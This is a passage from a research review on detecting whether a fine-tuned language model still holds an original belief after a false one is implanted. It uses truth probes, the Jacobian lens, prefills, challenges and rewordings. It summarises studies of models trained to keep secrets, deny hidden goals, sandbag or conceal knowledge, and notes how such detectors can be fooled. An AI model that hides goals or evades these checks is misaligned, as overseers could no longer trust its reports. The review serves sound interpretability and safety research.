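A probe learns whatever property separates the true statements in its training set from the false ones. That property may be truth, or it may be another that matches truth in the training set but not on the implanted claim.

Likelihood is the most obvious candidate for what a probe might track instead of truth, because true sentences about familiar subjects tend to have appeared in some form in the model's training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this by making statements progressively less like pretraining text and measuring how well probes could still separate true from false. It concluded that these internal representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to the training data. SDF trains the cake model on 40,000 documents in which 450°F is normal, which makes the implanted claim more familiar whether or not the model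 accepts it. A probe that tracks familiarity would score 450°F as true in both cases. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) lists other candidates, including sentence length, word frequency and whether people commonly hold a belief. Some of these have simple controls, such as including popular misconceptions and obscure truths so that the familiar statements aren't always the true ones.

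Second, the probe may track what the model is about to say. If a model answers every question truthfully while researchers collect its activations, the labels for "this is true" and "the model will choose this" are identical. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem in contexts where the model complies with a request for the truth. After reward training had changed the behaviour of one Gemma model, a probe scored 0.000 on it, where chance is about 0.5. The probe still separated true from false perfectly, but with the labels reversed, so a researcher who took the score at face value would have wrongly concluded that the information about truth was lost. The same mistake could make a suppressed cake model look revised, because 450°F is the answer it is about to give. Slocum and colleagues reduced this danger by writing the answer into the text instead of letting the model produce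 it, but the model may still compute which option it would have chosen.

A probe may also track whether some speaker would endorse a statement. In experiments with invented arithmetic, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) found that probes predicted truthful answers better when the model's training data contained a recognisable truthful persona. This suggests that truth probes may partly detect whether a reliable source would write the statement. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers some evidence that truth and endorsement can be separated. It found that the direction distinguishing falsehoods once widely believed from other falsehoods was almost perpendicular to its truth direction. But many bakers and textbooks endorse 450°F in the synthetic documents, so endorsement could still explain a high probe score.

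The choice of training data therefore largely determines what a probe measures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) treats its comparison of eight earlier probes mainly as a comparison of their training data, because all eight are linear and the data is the biggest difference between them. The instruction around a statement can also change the result. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained some probes on bare statements and others on statements with a request to judge their correctness. For many tasks, the directions learned by the two sets of probes had little in common, and probes trained on bare statements did not work consistently on statements with the request. A probe for the cake model should therefore be trained on statements in the same format as the ones it will score.

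### Old probes and retrained probes

Fine-tuning can also change how the model encodes truth. A probe trained on the predecessor model measures activations along the old direction, so it will underestimate the same information if the fine-tuned model stores it along a new direction.

Suppose the activations for the two cake statements differ only along the truth direction, and fine-tuning rotates this difference by an angle θ without changing its size. The old probe's score difference is then multiplied by cos θ. The predecessor's difference of 5.0 falls to 2.5 after a rotation of 60° and to 0 after 90°. At 120° it becomes −2.5, so the old probe rates the 450°F statement as better supported, even though the two statements' activations are as far apart as before.

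Probes trained before fine-tuning often still work afterwards. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests carried over to models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, even though the direction had moved. However, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall as the model's representations drift, while the behaviour it should detect continues.

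Retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model avoids this problem, but the new probe may detect marks left by the fine-tuning itself. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned five models to give wrong answers. The best probes on the original models separated honest from dishonest conditions with scores between 0.725 and 0.838, and fine-tuning raised the scores by 0.162 to 0.275. The paper points out that the increase may come from these marks rather than from a clearer internal distinction between honesty and dishonesty.

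It is therefore best to use both probes and to test each on ordinary facts in the fine-tuned model. If the old probe now fails on whether Paris is in France, it cannot be trusted on cakes. Both probes may classify ordinary facts correctly and still disagree about 450°F. In that case, they have learned two properties that match on every statement with a known answer but differ on the disputed one. Testing more ordinary facts of the same kind will not show which property is truth.

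Probe results can also depend on where in the text a researcher reads the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined what models represent about the authorship of a text before and after post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes from the base model still worked on the tokens of the text itself, but worked less well at the positions where the model forms its answer. From the middle of the network onward, the activations after the text accounted for the change in the models' answers. An analogous cake model would represent 350°F as correct while processing a recipe but lose that signal by the time it answered. Probing only the recipe would make this look like plain suppression, while probing only the answer would make it look like plain revision.

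Finally, information that a probe can decode may play no part in the model's behaviour. A trace of 350°F in the cake model, for example, could be left over from pretraining and have no effect on anything the model writes. Early studies found that probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, which seemed to show that models contained knowledge that their answers didn't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that the probes' advantage ranged from under 1% to more than 20%, depending on the model and dataset, but attributed most of it to better calibration. The probes had learned the threshold between correct and incorrect from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any.

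### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Since truth probes can track so many things besides truth, it would help to have criteria for calling a representation a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to describe it as a belief.

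Accuracy means that the representation should usually be right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise, it could not help explain why the model performs well. A probe can check accuracy directly, but only on settled questions, which cannot include the implanted claim. If we counted the cake model as accurate only when 350°F scored as true, we would be assuming that fine-tuning had failed. The authors start with true beliefs for practical reasons and leave systematically false ones, such as a successfully implanted claim, for a later extension.

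Coherence means that related statements should receive compatible scores. If "cakes bake at 450°F" has a probability of 0.90, its negation should have about 0.10, and a paraphrase should have about 0.90. The same method should work on combined statements, such as "cakes bake at 450°F and Paris is in France". Probes have failed such tests. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a dataset on which probes had been over 80% accurate. On common facts, accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Coherence alone does not show that a probe tracks truth, because a probe that tracked "most Westerners believe this" would also be fairly coherent.

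Uniformity means that the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, which allows a probe trained on companies and plants to work on cakes. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite cases in which even positive and negative statements about cities had different truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the directions for affirmative statements and for statements in general became more consistent as models became more capable. Researchers can use a probe to test uniformity across topics with known answers, but it is harder to establish that uniformity extends to a topic that fine-tuning has just altered, as it must for the probe to work on the cake model.

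The use condition says that the model should draw on the representation in deciding what to output. A probe cannot check this because it only reads activations. Researchers have to change the activations along the truth direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes suitably. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain should start to recommend something worse if an intervention makes it represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false. The change to expect also depends on the model's goal, since true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly.

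These conditions also define an in-between result more exactly. A fine-tuned model might score as true both direct statements that a cake should bake at 450°F and the statement "450°F is too hot for a cake." Its representation would still be accurate on ordinary facts but incoherent on this one subject. That would be stronger evidence for an in-between belief than a single score near 0.5.

### The Jacobian lens

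A probe needs labelled statements, and most of the confounds come from the labels. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no labels. It translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The older logit lens and tuned lens also do this, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they mainly estimate which token the model will predict next. The Jacobian lens measures how strongly the current activations push the model towards a word anywhere in its later output.

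It starts from a small change to the activations at layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations. A table of numbers called the Jacobian records how much each final activation shifts for each change at layer ℓ. Researchers average this table over many prompts and token positions to obtain a single matrix, J. For activations h, the lens gives

softmax(W · norm(J h)).

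Here norm rescales the result, W is the model's matrix for turning final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from the effects of one context. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), this lens differs from older ones in the operation applied to the activations before this final decoding.

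In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to look for signs of disbelief. They decoded a model's middle layers as it wrote each token of an answer, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared, including the Chinese equivalents that their Qwen model tends to use. If "wrong" ranks highly in the cake model's middle layers while it writes "450°F", that would be a sign of suppression.

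They developed this measure to evaluate prompt-conditioned SDF. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for each claim, whereas prompt-conditioned SDF trains one model on documents about many claims (1,025 in the main version), each preceded by a prompt tag stating the document's claim. After training, a researcher can put a new claim in the tag, and the model should treat it as true. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the claim as true without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

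The falsity measure behaved as expected in the comparison models. It was high when the original model processed a false claim. In models trained by ordinary SDF, it was high for false claims in general but low for the one each model had learned. In the prompt-conditioned model, it was also low for a new false claim in the tag, about as low as for a true claim.

This last result shows that a low falsity count cannot establish that a model's original answer has gone. The prompt-conditioned model had never trained on the new claim, so nothing in its training had specifically overwritten the original answer. The count also failed to track how firmly the models held their beliefs. The prompt-conditioned model gave up claims under pressure more readily than models trained by ordinary SDF, although their falsity counts were similar. A model absorbed in a role might also have no reason to represent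 the word "false" while it speaks.

The lens also has technical limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it works mainly with single tokens and is uninformative in the last layers, where it just reproduces the output. Sutradhar and Roger fitted their lens to the original model, so, like a probe fitted before fine-tuning, it could miss signs of disbelief that training had moved to a new direction. A high count of such signs after fine-tuning is therefore more informative than a low one.

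In their next experiment, they rewarded the model whenever it acted on the claim in the tag without naming the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose further and matched ordinary SDF on some tests. But they had mainly defined belief as acting on a claim without citing its source, and they warn that training for this behavior makes the scores harder to trust. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more firmly.

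Training models to pass a test can raise their scores while making a pass much weaker evidence of belief. Suppose that 90% of models that believe a claim pass a test, compared with 10% of models that do not. Believing models are then nine times as likely to pass, so a pass is strong evidence of belief. If developers train models to pass and the figures become 95% and 60%, believing models are only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. The models in this experiment were not trained directly on the lens measure, which makes it the more credible of the two measures. It would lose that advantage if developers started to reward low falsity counts.

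### How researchers establish what a model believes

Testing a detector of suppressed answers requires some models that disbelieve what they say. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that such models are hard to obtain. A model trained to assert a falsehood may be lying, but it may instead have come to believe the falsehood or be producing it by reflex. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained for hidden or deceptive behaviour and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Showing that a model privately believes something else is also a form of lie detection, so test sets may contain only the lies that some method can already catch.

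Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, deal with this by setting out in advance what counts as belief. They try to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They accept any one of three kinds of evidence for the belief:

1. The context contains clear evidence. If a tool has just reported that a test failed, a model that says it passed is stating a knowing falsehood.
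2. The model gives a different answer once researchers remove a pressure or incentive from the prompt. In one experiment they kept a question only if the model chose the same answer in all ten neutral trials, and then added a hint that pushed it towards another.
3. The model performs well on training data that it could not have predicted without accepting the claim.

Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, almost all of the first kind. Probes trained on it also detected falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone. One test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so similar denials were false in the first case and true in the second. For five of the eight models, the probes separated false denials from true ones with scores between 0.904 and 0.997.

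This is a large improvement on the results of Cooney and colleagues, who trained seven of these eight models. Their two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities were right 81% to 85% of the time on lies that a prompt requested, but only 50% to 65% of the time on lies that came from training. The models' beliefs had not changed between the two studies, so the earlier failure was largely due to the detectors. A negative probe result on the cake model could have the same cause. A simpler method did about as well as the new probes. It asks each model whether it responded truthfully and measures the probability the model gives to admitting the falsehood. Its median score was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the best type of probe.

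The exceptions are harder to interpret. For a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the probe scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model did not believe it had this goal when it denied it, and report that the score rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the behaviour. Another model had a hidden goal only when serving business customers. The probe flagged its denials to those customers but not the same denials to other users, perhaps because the persona it adopted with other users did not have the goal. Both explanations are plausible, but they infer what the model believed by assuming that the probe is reliable, which is what the test was meant to check.

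The cake model does not fit these criteria well. Its context does not include the claim that cakes bake at 350°F. The pressure to say 450°F is now in the weights, so it cannot be removed from the prompt. The training data supports both temperatures, and a model can predict recipes or synthetic documents without accepting the claims in them. A researcher can test a detector on cases that meet the criteria and then apply it to the cake model, but has to assume that suppression by fine-tuning produces similar activations. Kaleem's models with frozen lower layers are a closer match, because training hid their answers.

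## Prefilled answers and direct challenge

Probes require access to a model's activations, but two other kinds of test need only text. In a prefill, the tester supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. In a challenge, the tester asks the model, with varying pressure, whether it stands by its answer. Both are used to check whether the model still holds its original answer after being trained to give another. Prefills tend to err by drawing out answers the model does not hold, whereas challenges tend to miss answers it does hold.

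### What a different opening can release

Direct assertion training changes the model's preference at nearly the same place in every example, just after the question. If little else has changed, the model's old preference for "350" may return when an answer opens with other words, because the training barely covered such answers. A model that has revised its view of baking should still answer 450°F.

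The prefill test is less informative after SDF. Synthetic documents state the claim in the middle of many kinds of sentences, so there is no reason to expect the change to be concentrated in the first words of an answer. Directly edited models can revert to the old answer after particular prefixes.

The simplest version stops just before the temperature, so that the model has to supply it. For question q and opening c, the log-odds of the original answer against the implanted one are

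ℓ(c) = log [p(350 | q, c) / p(450 | q, c)].

The release score is the change that the opening produces:

R(c) = ℓ(c) − ℓ(no opening).

The wording of a single opening may hint at an answer, so researchers can use three of similar length and style, none of which contains a temperature. One is neutral, such as "For an ordinary cake, set the oven to". Another leans true by first mentioning gentle heat, and the third leans false by first mentioning fierce heat. The table gives invented scores for four models.

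| Model | ℓ with no opening | R, neutral | R, true-leaning | R, false-leaning | Mean of the two leaning scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned, 350°F suppressed | −4.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuned, belief revised | −4.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned, never learned 350°F | −4.6 | 0.6 | 5.6 | −4.2 | 0.7 |

Without an opening, the suppressed model favours 450°F by about 100 to 1. After the neutral opening it favours 350°F by about 4 to 1, so the odds have changed by a factor of about 400, or 6.0 in natural log units. Even the false-leaning opening moves it towards 350°F. The true-leaning opening moves the model that never learned 350°F by 5.6, but the false-leaning opening moves it almost as far the other way, so this model is merely suggestible. A researcher who tried only the true-leaning opening would see what looked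 like a release. Averaging the two leaning scores removes most of the effect of suggestion if the openings push equally hard, which researchers can roughly check using the predecessor.

The score also leaves out every other answer. If "350" has a probability of 0.004 and "450" a probability of 0.001, the log-odds are 1.4 in favour of the original answer, but the model will almost always give neither. Researchers should report the two probabilities as well as the score. If both are tiny, the original answer may have been destroyed.

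### Models trained to censor

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured how much knowledge prefills recover from models not built for the experiment. They mainly tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which a Chinese developer had trained to censor politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse questions on these topics or answer them falsely, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge.

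The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 for tuning and 90 for testing. To grade the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, keeping only facts that recurred across its answers and that a third model judged correct. They then sampled ten answers to each question with each method. The table shows the average percentage of reference facts that an answer mentioned, and the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one.

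| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts mentioned | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts mentioned | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 44.9 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 45.4 |
| Prefilled answer | 52.3 | 29.0 | 21.5 | 48.3 |
| Completion without chat formatting | 53.5 | 16.9 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Truthful answers to other questions placed first | 72.3 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.4 |
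| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 82.0 | 3.9 | 82.0 | 3.9 |

The prefill turned the question into the start of a sentence and added no information. It helped the larger model moderately. In the smaller model, it cut refusals from 17.6% to 9.0% and brought out more facts, but it did not lower the rate of falsehoods.

Completion without chat formatting embeds the question in ordinary text for the model to continue, without the cues that mark an assistant's reply. It reduced falsehoods much more, and the effect carried over to larger models. The share of answers with a falsehood fell from 37.6% to 5.6% in DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from 43.8% to 13.8% in Qwen3.5-397B.

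No method removed all the falsehoods. Some of those that remained may be ordinary errors, since even GPT-4.1-mini contradicted a reference fact in 3.9% of its answers. Errors at that rate could account for most of what was left in DeepSeek-R1, but not in the Qwen models. Forced continuations can also fail completely. Qwen3-32B's answers became slightly less accurate when the researchers made it continue the user's side of the conversation. A single failed prefill is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost its original answer.

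The evidence for retained knowledge is strongest when the method could not have taught the model the facts. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, so any new facts in its answers must have come from the model itself. Across ten answers per question, the share of facts that it stated correctly more often than it contradicted them rose from 26.5% to 73.2%.

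Both models could also recognise many of their own false answers. The researchers showed each model one of its answers as if a different model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B was right 86.3% of the time and the smaller model 83.2%, with truthful and untruthful answers weighted equally. GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8% and 96.3% on the same answers. When the researchers asked each model whether its own last response had been inaccurate, the scores fell to 75.3% and 34.4%. The smaller model did worse than guessing, and a researcher who used only this question might have concluded that it could not tell truth from falsehood on these subjects. A researcher testing the cake model should present the 450°F recipe both as the model's own work and as somebody else's.

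The researchers could be sure that these models still had the knowledge because the models sometimes gave correct answers without any special method. The cake model says 450°F every time, so we don't have the same evidence that it still knows the correct answer.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Censored LLMs*, researchers had to infer the hidden knowledge from occasional lapses. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the knowledge into the models themselves. One group of models learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, another to follow an encoded instruction without revealing what it was, and a third to tailor advice to the user's gender while denying that they knew it.

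Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers checked that the models used them. For example, a successfully trained model should keep choosing its secret word when asked for hints about any word it likes. On such tasks, the trained models did far better than the original models and about as well as an original model that had the secret in its prompt. This check is worth repeating in other studies, because without it, a prefill that fails to reveal the secret might just mean that the training didn't work.

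A smaller model then tried to guess each secret from the outputs. It succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender when the outputs came from a prefilled answer or a forced continuation of the user's turn. Both methods did poorly on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that had strongly suppressed one English token, and success improved when they combined the prefill with a request for the word in another language. A prefill can therefore fail to release an answer because training has suppressed the word itself. If fine-tuning had lowered the probability of "350" wherever cakes come up, the release score would stay low even if the model still represented the old temperature. Asking for the temperature in Celsius might reveal it.

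The study shows that a model can deny knowledge it is using, and that a prefill can expose that knowledge. Because these secrets did not contradict anything the models had learned before, the study does not test whether an old belief survives training on a new one.

### What else a prefill can do

A prefill may supply the answer. If the opening is "Cakes bake at 350°F because", a fluent model can give reasons for 350°F without ever having held that view. Ending the prefill before the temperature avoids this problem. If a researcher wants to see the reasons, a good control is to give the cake model the same opening with 275°F in place of 350°F. If the model defends both temperatures equally well, its defence of 350°F reflects a tendency to continue the prefill rather than retained knowledge. The comparison model that never learned 350°F should also receive both openings.

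The opening may also change who seems to be speaking. In the completion format that worked best for Casademunt and colleagues, the text presented the next speaker as an unbiased system, in contrast to a censored one. The models often went on to state falsehoods as examples of what the censored system would say. The knowledge was certainly the model's own, but the model may have been answering as a character. A model playing a persona can even defend a claim that a prefill put into its answer. To separate the two effects, researchers can change only the opening, then only the speaker. If 350°F appears only with a new speaker, role-play explains it as well as suppression does.

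Removing the chat format also makes the cake model's answers harder to interpret. When the model continues a web page, it predicts what such a page would contain, and most baking pages give 350°F. It could therefore write 350°F even if it now believed 450°F was correct. The text it continues should be about which temperature is correct, rather than the start of another typical recipe.

Truthful answers to other questions earlier in the context made the censored models more accurate, as the table shows. The models may have imitated those answers, but Casademunt and colleagues found that filling the context with random chat also produced a clear improvement. They suspect that most of the benefit came from the amount of earlier conversation, which seems to weaken the effect of censorship training. A test with truthful examples should therefore use filler of the same length as a control. If the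 model answers 350°F as often after filler as after truthful examples, imitation cannot be the main cause, and retention becomes more plausible.

Finally, the model may react to words it did not write. In one experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was an even chance someone else had written the start of its response, and asked it to judge whether this had happened. The paper reports that post-trained models recognise their own text and respond to it differently.

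In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how such recognition affects answers. They collected trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept only those that each model expressed consistently across seven rewordings. They then inserted text in the model's turn that argued for or against its usual choice. In one condition, this text was unfinished reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from reasoning that opposed its preference 48.6% of the time. In the other cases, it went along with the reasoning, even though it had made the opposite choice in all seven rewordings.

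If a model often goes along with an opening that contradicts a settled preference, then a cake model that goes along with a prefill stating the original answer, 350°F, may still be settled on 450°F. It is more informative if the model turns back to 450°F. In all eight models tested, the odds of moving away from the text were between 6.5 and 32.4 times as high when it opposed the model's usual choice as when it supported that choice. Most of the resistance was therefore a response to what the text said, and not just to the fact that the model hadn't written it.

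Noticing an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated across models, with a correlation of 0.08. Differences in style mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign, and differences in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. A matched control, in which an opening in the same style supports 450°F, is therefore needed even if the cake model is asked whether it wrote the opening. Taking the wording from the model's own earlier answers also helps. In one experiment, the software had added hidden formatting tags to the messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the text was not its own, and removing them changed the results substantially.

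### Challenging the model directly

In a direct challenge, the model writes its whole answer but is given a reason to reconsider. Slocum and colleagues tried three kinds of challenge on models they had prompted, edited with AlphaEdit or trained by SDF. In the first, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, they showed it a text that supported the implanted claim and asked what was wrong with the text. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet debated the model for four turns, pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim was false.

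Prompted models abandoned the implanted claims most clearly when challenged. One such claim was that Kansas voters passed a constitutional amendment on abortion by 52% to 48% in August 2022, when they actually rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model said that the amendment had been defeated, while the SDF model repeated the false result and gave details of its consequences. Like the prompted model, the edited model gave the true result, but edits of this kind often failed to instil the claim at all, so its answer does not necessarily show that it abandoned a belief when challenged.

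In debate, prompted models often abandoned the claim. SDF models argued back, cited supporting details from the universe context and sometimes tried to convert their opponent. They defended egregious claims, such as the cake temperature, much less consistently. Asking for a critique substantially reduced belief in these claims, and in some cases the models found the error more often when the researchers attributed the text to a different model.

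Slocum and colleagues also found that telling SDF models more about how they had been trained lowered belief only slightly. Teaching a model about SDF beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of an article on the method, made no difference. Surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses, which might have disrupted a simple reflex to its wording, had no effect either. When the researchers pointed out known facts that were incompatible with a claim, the models tended to reconcile the two with vague remarks about nuance.

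Belief in the implanted claims did fall sharply in one challenge, a simulated task where a web search returned a full account of the truth. But when the researchers gave the unedited model a search result containing the false account, it shifted towards the falsehood to a similar degree for most kinds of claim. The models were deferring to an authoritative document, whether it was true or false. Any challenge test should include this control, because abandoning an implanted belief doesn't show that the belief was shallow if the model would abandon a true one under the same pressure.

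*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found a similar ordering under a different form of pressure. A user first asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative sources disagree. Models trained by SDF on a single fact kept the false claim most often, followed by prompt-conditioned models and then the original model with the claim in its prompt. SDF models also kept the claim most often when the user's question assumed the truth, so that the model had to contradict the user to maintain it.

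### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning might expose a belief that conflicts with the rest of the model's knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and six implanted claims, of which two were egregious, two were subtle and two were about events before the knowledge cutoff. They asked for between 0 and 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for between five seconds and a working day, or forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. In every condition, they told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether that knowledge contradicted other facts.

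None of these methods consistently reduced belief. The model switched answers during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually from the false answer to the true one on egregious claims and from the true answer to the false one on more plausible claims. It generally reached an answer early and spent the rest of its reasoning supporting it.

That makes a long chain of reasoning weaker evidence than it appears. If the model settled on 450°F in the first fifty tokens, a thousand tokens defending that answer are not an independent check of it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning does not reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs, and that future training might. Their test stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. A model that could reason productively for longer might do better.

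### Resistance under revision and concealment

Belief revision predicts resistance. A model that regards 450°F as an ordinary fact has no more reason to give it up after a warning than to give up the boiling point of water. But a model trained well enough to conceal 350°F would also resist, because it would keep hiding that figure when told to say what it really believes or when challenged in a debate. Suppression without any motive could also cause resistance, if the topic of cakes triggers the block and the user's objections don't affect it.

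The secret-keeping models show that this is possible in practice. Cywiński and colleagues included hostile questions in the training data to teach the models not to disclose their secrets. The models also resisted long prompts full of examples in which an assistant gave its secret away. Yet they used the secrets in their other answers, and for two of the three groups a prefill usually exposed the secrets. Refusing to reveal a word is easier than arguing for a false temperature over four turns, but an SDF model can take its arguments from its training documents.

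Models can also become more resistant to challenge for reasons that have little to do with belief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, training the prompt-conditioned model not to cite its prompt also made it stick to claims more often when users pushed back, although the reward was for how it answered direct and indirect questions. In debate, Jose and Stastny's model also defended a view that did not protect it in later training.

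Ordinary pretence is easier to rule out. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. It dropped the pretence much more often than SDF models dropped their claims, at least for subtle falsehoods and events before the knowledge cutoff. They do not report the same gap for egregious claims, so the result helps little with the cake model. Smith and colleagues still consider role-play a possible explanation for beliefs implanted by SDF. High stakes might also expose some concealment, if the model prioritises avoiding harm over keeping up the deception, but they would not affect a simple block.

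When a model is challenged, a switch to the right answer is more informative than a refusal to change. A cake model that has lost the original answer can still abandon 450°F when told that its training was false, but it might then answer 400°F or say that it is no longer sure. If it switches directly to 350°F across many rewordings of this warning, it has probably kept that figure. It may still be giving the best-known alternative instead of the temperature it considers correct. The copy trained on true documents about 350°F provides a check. If the same warning makes that copy switch to some other well-known temperature, the warning is producing the change, and the cake model's return to 350°F is weaker evidence that it believed 350°F all along.

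## Rewording, translation and question format

If the cake model gives 450°F only when a question resembles its training data, it may have learned a narrow rule and kept 350°F for everything else. Researchers can check by asking for the same fact in wording, formats and languages that are less and less like those in the training data. The results are easy to over-interpret, because models are also inconsistent about facts that nobody has tampered with.

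### Grading distance from the training data

Suppose direct assertion training used a single English question, "What temperature should I bake a cake at?" The variations below are ordered roughly from closest to that question to farthest from it.

| Variation | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How hot should the oven be for a sponge?" | The words of the question |
| Longer text | The question comes halfway through a letter about a birthday party | The surroundings |
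| Multiple choice | "Is it 300, 350, 400 or 450°F?" | The model sees the possible answers |
| Yes or no | "Is 450°F right for a cake?" | The answer no longer contains the figure |
| Reversed question | "What do people bake at 450°F?" | The figure moves into the question |
| Same script | The question in German | Most of the words |
| Different script | The question in Hindi | Nearly all the tokens |

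How well fine-tuned knowledge carries over to another format depends on the training format. *From Style to Facts* (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 models on several formats and tested them on others. Training on questions and answers improved the models' ability to fill in blanks in Wikipedia text, but training on Wikipedia articles did not improve their answers to questions.

Changing the answer format can change the result even when the question is simple. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested methods that edit a fact directly in the weights. Methods that almost always produced the new answer did much worse when the model was tested on labeling a statement of the same fact true or false. This suggests that the edits tied certain words to a subject without changing much else. A yes-or-no test should ask about both temperatures, because a model that tends to answer "yes" will otherwise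 seem to believe whichever one the question mentions.

Two other variations cause trouble for the cake claim in particular. The reversed question has no single right answer, since people also bake bread and pizza at 450°F. German recipes use Celsius, so the answer that fits the claim in a natural German question is about 230°C instead of the usual 180°C, and the question tests conversion as well as belief.

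### Measuring consistency

Let b be the share of answers in one format that give the implanted claim, and m the average of b over k formats. A simple measure of how far the formats disagree is

S = [(1/k) Σ (b − m)²] / [m(1 − m)], summed over the formats.

S is 0 when every format gives the same rate, and 1 when each format always gives the same answer but that answer differs between formats. The invented models below have the same average.

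| Model | English question | English paraphrase | English yes or no | German | Hindi | Chinese | Average m | Split S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Fading with distance | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Cleanly split | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

The average alone would suggest that all three models half believe the claim, even though the last model's answer depends entirely on the language and never varies within one. With few questions, chance alone produces some disagreement (S of about 0.1 with ten questions per format), so the predecessor model needs the same test. Answers that give neither temperature need their own column.

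*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which includes a false cake-baking claim, averages three measures, one of them multiple choice, into a single belief score. The marking scheme can also change the result. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), counting approximately correct answers raised Qwen3 models' scores by 26 to 28 percentage points when they had learned each fact from one repeated statement, and by 3 to 4 points when they had trained on varied examples.

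### Repeated falsehoods in continued pretraining

In *Layer of Truth*, which first appeared in October 2025, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tracked how models' answers changed during continued pretraining. They paired well-established facts with plausible false alternatives, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, and wrote each pair in many styles and question formats. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on text about 52 of these facts. The false version made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of that text.

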